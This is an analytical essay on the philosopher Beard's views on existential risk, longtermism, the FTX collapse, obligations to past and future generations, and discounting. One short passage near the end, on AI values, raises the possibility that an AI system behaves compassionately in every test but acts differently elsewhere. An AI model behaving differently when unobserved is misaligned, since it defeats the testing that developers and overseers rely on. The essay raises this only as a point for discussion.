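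The interviewer, Nathan Robinson, then asks which premise of longtermism is false, since a longtermist could accept the strange conclusions. Torres first answers that nobody can predict the world in a million years, so we should concentrate on problems we understand, such as poverty and climate change. This is a good objection to plans for the distant future, but a weaker one to preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the next few decades, because we don't need to know what our descendants will do to know that extinction would prevent it. Torres also answers that it is no great loss if happy people never come to exist, which is the disagreement over Linda, who was never born, on a much larger scale.

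Beard and Torres differ in how they value future well-being and human extinction. In the 2021 essay, Torres says we should care equally about people whether they live today or in two billion years. The paper that Beard co-wrote in 2024 argues that our concern for future well-being should diminish over time. On this question Torres is closer to the longtermists than Beard is. According to the publisher's description, Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) argues that extinction would be very bad in most circumstances but that the outcome might, on balance, be good. Beard has spent years looking for arguments that extinction would be a grave wrong, and in their anthology Beard and Hobson call avoiding it "a project worth pursuing".

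### Do the criticisms apply to Ord?

Haydn Belfield, a longtermist who worked with Beard at CSER, answered Torres's short book in March 2021. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, he accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but says they miss newer versions of longtermism, above all the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, but he does not say what that potential is. He thinks humanity should first make itself safe and then decide what to do with its future in a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of the question. If humanity chose never to leave Earth or change human biology, Belfield says, longtermists would not have to consider this a catastrophe.

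Cremer and Kemp don't think this solves the problem, because we can't make humanity's potential safe without already having some idea of what would destroy it. Someone who values freedom most might see worldwide surveillance as the catastrophe, while someone who fears engineered viruses might see it as protection. Governments have to choose between these views before any Long Reflection can begin. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody wants some futures, such as a nuclear winter, so Ord's approach works best for extinction and worst for the other outcomes his definition includes.

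Belfield also says longtermists need not be total utilitarians, because Ord draws on other traditions, including our obligations to past generations. Beard makes a similar argument from the sacrifices of our ancestors. Cremer and Kemp rightly reply that such arguments explain why extinction matters, but not why the distant future should outweigh everything else. Belfield successfully defends the view that the long-term future is a key moral priority, but strong longtermism needs more support than he gives it.

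His answer on tiny probabilities is less successful. Belfield notes that Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and says that good policies might reduce it by 1–10%. A reader replied that donors can rarely buy a whole policy. They might instead spend $50 million to make a strong arms control agreement 1–5% more likely. Suppose the agreement would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and the donation makes it 1% more likely. The donation then lowers the risk by 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, which is far larger than the reduction of 10⁻²⁰ in Bostrom's example. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 800,000 of them in expectation, at about $60 each, without counting future people. If these optimistic figures are roughly right, a donor can support arms control without longtermism.

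Belfield is right that every theory that judges acts by their results risks justifying atrocities, but the size of the imagined future makes the problem worse. An ordinary utilitarian might kill one person to save five, while someone who expects 10⁵⁴ future lives could justify killing almost any number.

Belfield shares some of Torres's priorities. He thinks Ord ranks climate change and nuclear war too low, so a longtermist can worry about the risks Torres accuses longtermists of neglecting.

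In the comments on Belfield's post, CSER's co-director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected strongly to how Torres wrote about other researchers. He said that some colleagues had nevertheless wanted to present parts of Torres's critique in a "more constructive and less polemical way", citing the papers by Beard and Torres as examples. This is Ó hÉigeartaigh's description, not Beard's, but it fits *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, which is much milder than anything Torres wrote alone in 2021.

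### FTX

In November 2022 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange worth $32 billion, collapsed within days. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) reported that he had secretly moved clients' money to a hedge fund he also owned and lost at least $1 billion of it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

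The collapse of FTX hurt effective altruism because so much of the movement's money depended on Sam Bankman-Fried. Torres says the movement had $46.1 billion in committed funding beforehand, and that part of this disappeared overnight. In *How could we have avoided this*, a post on the movement's forum, an effective altruist admits members had known that Bankman-Fried held a very high proportion of the movement's wealth.

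People disagreed about whether the movement's ideas were to blame. MacAskill had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, FTX's grant-making arm, and resigned. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote that if anyone had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles" of effective altruism. Vox blamed "profound philosophical errors". Cremer lists Vox's Future Perfect section among the outlets that effective altruist donors had paid for, so such funding does not always prevent criticism.

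An imaginary bet that the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried earlier in 2022 shows why people suspected his philosophy. As *What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism* (2022) describes it, the bet had a 51% chance of doubling the number of worlds and a 49% chance of destroying them all. The expected number of worlds after one bet is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so anyone who simply maximises that number should accept, and should accept again every time Cowen repeats the offer. After ten bets the expected number has risen to about 1.22, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840.

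This is a strong objection to maximising expected value without limit, an approach Cremer and Kemp had already warned against relying on. But it doesn't show that such reasoning caused the fraud, because people steal from customers for many other reasons. FTX is better evidence for Cremer's complaint that the movement relied too heavily on a few rich donors.

Effective altruism survived, but some of its main institutions have changed. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Criticism has continued too. Adam Becker attacked effective altruism and related movements in *More Everything Forever*, and in July 2026 Torres wrote in The Nation about the push to digitise humanity.

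### Beard's anthology after FTX

Beard does not appear to have made any public statement about FTX, so their view of it is unclear. The 2024 anthology is the fullest evidence of their views on the field after FTX's collapse. In it, they and Hobson included "Democratising Risk" and seven other chapters that Kemp wrote or co-wrote.

This selection shows only that Beard and Hobson thought the critique deserved readers, since editors often print work they disagree with. In their introduction they summarise Cremer and Kemp's argument without saying whether they accept it, but they make some similar criticisms. They say that the field's focus on technological hazards is "arguably" disproportionate, and that many researchers also think those technologies are well worth developing.

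Beard and Hobson also compare traditional thinking about catastrophe to the story of Noah, in which one man receives a warning and saves his family. They would rather prevent disasters by giving more people the power to act than put the interests of "elite latter-day Noahs" first. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, although Beard and Hobson do not call for the same citizens' assemblies.

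Beard is more positive than Cremer and Kemp about Existential Risk Studies as it is, and thinks the field is already moving away from speculation and alarm. Cremer and Kemp ask scholars to revise or abandon the techno-utopian approach. Torres rejects longtermism altogether but still studies human extinction. Beard wants to keep the field and change it from within, alongside researchers whose ethics they do not share.

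## What does Beard want existential risk research to do instead?

People with different ethics can work together to prevent extinction only if each has a reason to prevent it. Beard has looked for reasons that don't depend on making the future population as large as possible, mostly in papers with Patrick Kaczmarek, who also worked at CSER. Beard alone wrote *Existential Hope*, a book about how people might act on such reasons.

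### What future people could claim from us

Contractualists judge an act by whether we could justify it to each person it affects. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons count, so nobody can object on behalf of the universe's total happiness. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, concluded that contractualists can object to the pain, early deaths and psychological trauma that extinction would cause, but not to the millions of births it would prevent, because someone who is never created cannot bear a loss.

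Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, answer with Parfit's idea that a life can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. They argue that a person who exists and is glad to be alive has a reason to reject a principle that would have prevented their birth. Most people also think that creating a child who will suffer constantly wrongs that child. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that if a burden that comes with existence can count, a benefit can too.

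The comparison shows that effects on a person can matter morally even when they come from creating that person. It is not exact, because the happy child we never create, unlike the suffering child, does not exist and cannot complain.

The philosopher Johann Frick has defended the opposing view, that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad. One of his reasons is that governments deciding whether to make a road safer ignore the well-being of the descendants of the people it would save. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that governments ignore these descendants because they know so little about them. When we can predict an effect on future people, as with genetic screening for disabilities, we do take it into account. But Frick could accept this, since improving the lives of people who will exist anyway is different from adding more people.

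If possible people had claims as strong as ours, almost everything we do would wrong somebody, because almost any choice affects who is born. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore give a living person's claim to be better off priority over a possible person's claim to exist, even when the possible person would gain far more. On this view, extinction is wrong partly because of the lives it would prevent, but those lives do not automatically outweigh the needs of people alive today. They do not say how much priority the living should get, and they admit that their arguments could not force an unwilling contractualist to agree.

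### What we owe the dead

The argument from our ancestors' sacrifices comes from Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019). It is meant to apply even if everyone now alive agreed to let humanity die out.

Kaczmarek and Beard base it on a case about a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, which shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice. More generally, Kaczmarek and Beard hold that if someone makes a great sacrifice they had no duty to make, so that others can achieve a greater good, those others wrong them by failing to promote that good.

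In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard try to answer the two main criticisms that Finneron-Burns made in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). One is that we cannot betray the trust of people with whom we never agreed anything. If I give my neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will save it for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen, she thinks they have betrayed nobody. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that I trusted my neighbours to respond to moral reasons, and that they had a reason to make the most of my gift, even if their own needs justified the kitchen. This reply also avoids implying that we must do whatever our ancestors wanted. On their view, we need not preserve an empire because a soldier died for it, since we owe him a response to good reasons and not obedience to his wishes.

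Her stronger objection is that the argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence, which many of the philosophers it is meant to persuade would deny. If nobody benefits from being born, it is unclear what good humanity would waste by ending itself.

Kaczmarek and Beard answer that they need only the weak assumption that a good life is good for the person who lives it, not that anyone has a duty to create that person. They point to our gratitude towards Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Many people now alive would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so they cannot say that Petrov made them better off than they would otherwise have been. They are still grateful to him, and their gratitude seems reasonable.

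This is a good answer to the charge that the argument assumes its own conclusion, but it leaves open how much we owe. Kaczmarek and Beard say that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, so a longer and happier future would presumably do more to honour the past. The size of the future therefore still matters to some extent.

Our duties to the past don't outweigh everything else, because nobody can oblige others to give up more than they gave up themselves. That limit alone would permit very heavy demands, since some of our ancestors gave their lives. But Kaczmarek and Beard add that these duties should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life.

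### How much should the distant future count?

Longtermists usually hold that a year of happiness matters equally whenever it occurs. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, a 2024 article for The Monist, disagree. They start from a formula that economists derive from the work of Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which we should discount future goods, g is economic growth, and η measures how quickly extra goods lose their value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, is the pure time preference, a discount on well-being itself that Ramsey called "ethically indefensible".

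Beard and Kaczmarek defend giving some priority to people alive now, without claiming that future happiness is worth less in itself. They compare this priority to a parent's special concern for their own child, which does not imply that other children matter less. Their main argument is that we can affect the future but the future cannot affect us. In one analogy, injured miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can use the tunnel between them only to go from A to B. Miners in A can get help only from people in A, while those in B can get it from either shaft. If every rescuer treated all the injured equally, those in B would receive more care, so rescuers in A should give some priority to A. Similarly, only we can help people alive now, whereas future people can get help from us and from one another.

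Beard and Kaczmarek also think it would be unfair to ask too much of earlier generations. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the first generation could make, and that would bring a small gain to every generation after it. If all well-being counts equally, those gains add up without limit, and the first generation should keep sacrificing more. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that people today have no duty to pay for such a project if its benefits exceed its cost by less than the long-term interest rate.

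Beard and Kaczmarek say that this does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction. They call the effect "relatively small and unimportant", and say that securing a future for humanity becomes far more important compared with maximising the well-being in it. They contrast this with Bostrom's argument about what is lost by delaying space settlement, which they present as a case for reaching technological maturity as fast as possible. That misstates his conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, which is that standard utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace.

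The size of the effect depends on the discount rate, which Beard and Kaczmarek do not specify. If humanity lasted forever with today's population and quality of life, a steady discount of 1% a year would make its whole future worth about 100 years of present well-being. Beckstead valued a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million at 10,000 years of human existence. With the discount, it would be worth a millionth of 100 years, which is less than an hour. For 8 billion people, that still comes to roughly 800,000 years of life, so the project may well be worth funding, but it would no longer outrank almost everything else. At 0.1% a year, the allowance the economist Nicholas Stern made for the risk of extinction, the whole future would be worth about 1,000 years.

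A steady discount also has consequences that are hard to accept. At 1% a year, one death today outweighs more than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years, so we could justify burying dangerous waste cheaply and letting it leak on our descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek would presumably say that later generations can deal with the leak. But what if we knew they wouldn't? Beard and Kaczmarek raise a very similar question in a footnote, call it an important challenge and leave it for future work.

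Extinction is different from the leak because nobody would be left to deal with it afterwards. The reasoning about the mineshafts therefore supports discounting problems that later people can solve for themselves, but gives much less reason to discount a catastrophe that only we can prevent. A single yearly rate discounts both in the same way.

### Hope without a utopia

Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined existential hope by expected value, so a lucky discovery that made space settlement cheap could count, even if nobody had meant to improve anything. For Beard, hope depends on what people choose to do. CSER's announcement of a talk by Beard describes this hope as the possibility that humanity is the first species that can both contemplate its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. Someone can have this hope even if they think the odds are poor and haven't decided how many people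 the future should contain.

According to its publisher, Beard's *Existential Hope* (2025) argues that humanity's future depends on people overcoming their sense of individual powerlessness and finding shared hopes. According to Stephen Cherry's *Book review* (2025) in the Church Times, Beard thinks hope comes from courage, curiosity and compassion, because people need all three to confront their problems, learn about them and tackle them together. Cherry, a priest, was surprised by how little use Beard had for religious stories about the apocalypse. He also reports that Beard criticises heroic action and the pursuit of utopia, and ends the book with Archbishop Desmond Tutu explaining "ubuntu", an idea that emphasises community and relationships.

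Beard spoke about utopia again in an early 2026 interview for Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*. The hosts' summary says that aiming for a "happy ever after" state of the world might be dangerous, and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. There is a good case for this. People who believe they know the perfect final state can justify almost any harm done to reach it, and have little reason to listen to anyone who wants something else. A generation that tries to leave things somewhat better can see some of the results, and the next generation can correct its mistakes.

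But gradual improvement works only while mistakes can still be corrected. It cannot reverse extinction, and it may not be able to undo a worldwide dictatorship that controls every army and source of information. So even someone who rejects utopia has to avoid some outcomes at almost any stage. This brings Beard closer to Ord, who also puts safety first. The remaining difference is that Ord's Long Reflection would end in a decision, while Beard seems to expect each generation to go on deciding for itself.

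The interview's Acast page, *How your personal moral compass helps you build a better world*, lists as topics both "protopia", a state of steady improvement, and "viatopia", MacAskill's term for a society that is well placed to reach a very good future. Viatopia also leaves the destination open, so a longtermist need not be a utopian in the sense Beard rejects.

### Who decides about AI, and what values should it have?

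The hosts of the 2026 interview say the broad mix of people Beard wants to hear from on AI would contribute real-world experience. For example, experts can estimate how often a medical system makes mistakes, but patients and nurses may know better which mistakes matter most and how staff behave when the system is wrong. Ordinary experience is less useful for judging whether a new model could help somebody make a virus, so specialists would still need to explain the danger before the public decides how much of it to accept.

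Foresight Institute's summary suggests that building AI systems with compassion and curiosity about human values may be safer than giving them a rigid list of rules. Rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. In Petrov's case, a machine that had to report every warning as an attack might have started a war. A system curious about what people value could also ask them when it is unsure.

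However, compassion is much harder to test for than obedience to a rule. A developer can check whether a system ever gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but a system may behave compassionately in every test and still act differently elsewhere. Developers could reasonably want both, with firm rules for the few worst cases and judgement for the rest.

### Changing how researchers work

Some of the changes Beard favours are already in use. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed methods for estimating the probability of disasters, comparing them on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and usefulness for policy. They criticised researchers for repeating poorly made estimates when better methods existed.

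Using several methods helps because differences between their results show researchers which assumptions to check. Suppose experts in a survey put the chance of an accidental nuclear war at 1% a year. A researcher who estimates each step towards war might assume one serious false alarm per decade and a 1% chance that each leads to a launch, which gives 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1% a year. The second figure isn't necessarily better, but readers can see and question its assumptions. The experts' figure may be higher because they know of more false alarms or are thinking of other ways a war could start.

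In their chapter "Existential Change", Beard and Kemp reject the question of whether climate change "is" an existential risk. A researcher who answers "no" because warming could never destroy civilisation by itself can miss how it makes other threats more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a major war, and one such war in ten would lead to the collapse of civilisation. The risk of collapse from war is then 0.1%. If climate change weakened food supplies so much that three such wars in ten would lead to collapse, the risk would triple to 0.3%.

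In the Monist article, Beard and Kaczmarek make a related complaint about economics. They say that Stern and his critic William Nordhaus both assumed the economy would keep growing forever, with or without action on the climate, and disagreed about how heavily to discount the later gains from acting now. Under that assumption, nobody can ask whether climate change might leave our descendants poorer than we are, or leave us with no descendants.

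Researchers at CSER have also used ParEvo, a method devised by the evaluation specialist Rick Davies, to let groups explore possible futures together. Each participant adds a short passage to a story about what happens next. In the next round, participants choose which existing stories to continue, so some storylines develop further and others end. The group can then discuss which futures seem likely or desirable. The exercise may reveal a chain of events that no single expert would have thought of. It doesn't measure how probable that chain is, and a group of similar people may keep choosing similar stories.

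Beard has also worked inside politics. In their Foresight Institute profile, they list establishing an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of members of the British Parliament. Such a group can draw attention to neglected dangers, but it cannot make laws, and its members are not a cross-section of the public.

### Can ordinary judgement deal with extraordinary dangers?

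Participation can take too long in some emergencies. A government facing a new virus cannot wait months for a citizens' assembly to decide whether to close its airports. It could ask the assembly beforehand which powers it should have and when it must give them up, but only for emergencies somebody has foreseen. Assemblies may also be unrepresentative if only people with spare time can attend, and no selection method can include people who have not been born. The Acast page lists the trade-offs of bottom-up decision-making among the interview's topics, so Beard has at least discussed them.

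The hosts present a person's own sense of "the right thing to do" as a practical guide to improving the world, but it has a different weakness. Most people's moral judgement responds more strongly to suffering they can see than to a disaster that has never happened, so somebody who relies on it may give generously after an earthquake and never think about laboratory safety.

The book's conclusion, as Cherry reports it, gives part of an answer. Beard thinks the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already oppressing and dehumanising its most vulnerable members. If so, people who respond to suffering they can see will often be working against the larger danger as well. This is plausible for war and authoritarian government, which harm many people long before they threaten everyone. It is much less plausible for an asteroid or an accidental release from a laboratory, which might harm no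 one beforehand.

For those dangers Beard has to rely on curiosity. A curious person can learn that laboratories have accidents and that some viruses could spread around the world, and may then feel responsible for something they had ignored. But curiosity is not enough to decide how much money to move from earthquake relief to laboratory safety. For that they need to estimate how likely each disaster is and how much difference their money would make, and effective altruists have spent years trying to improve such estimates.
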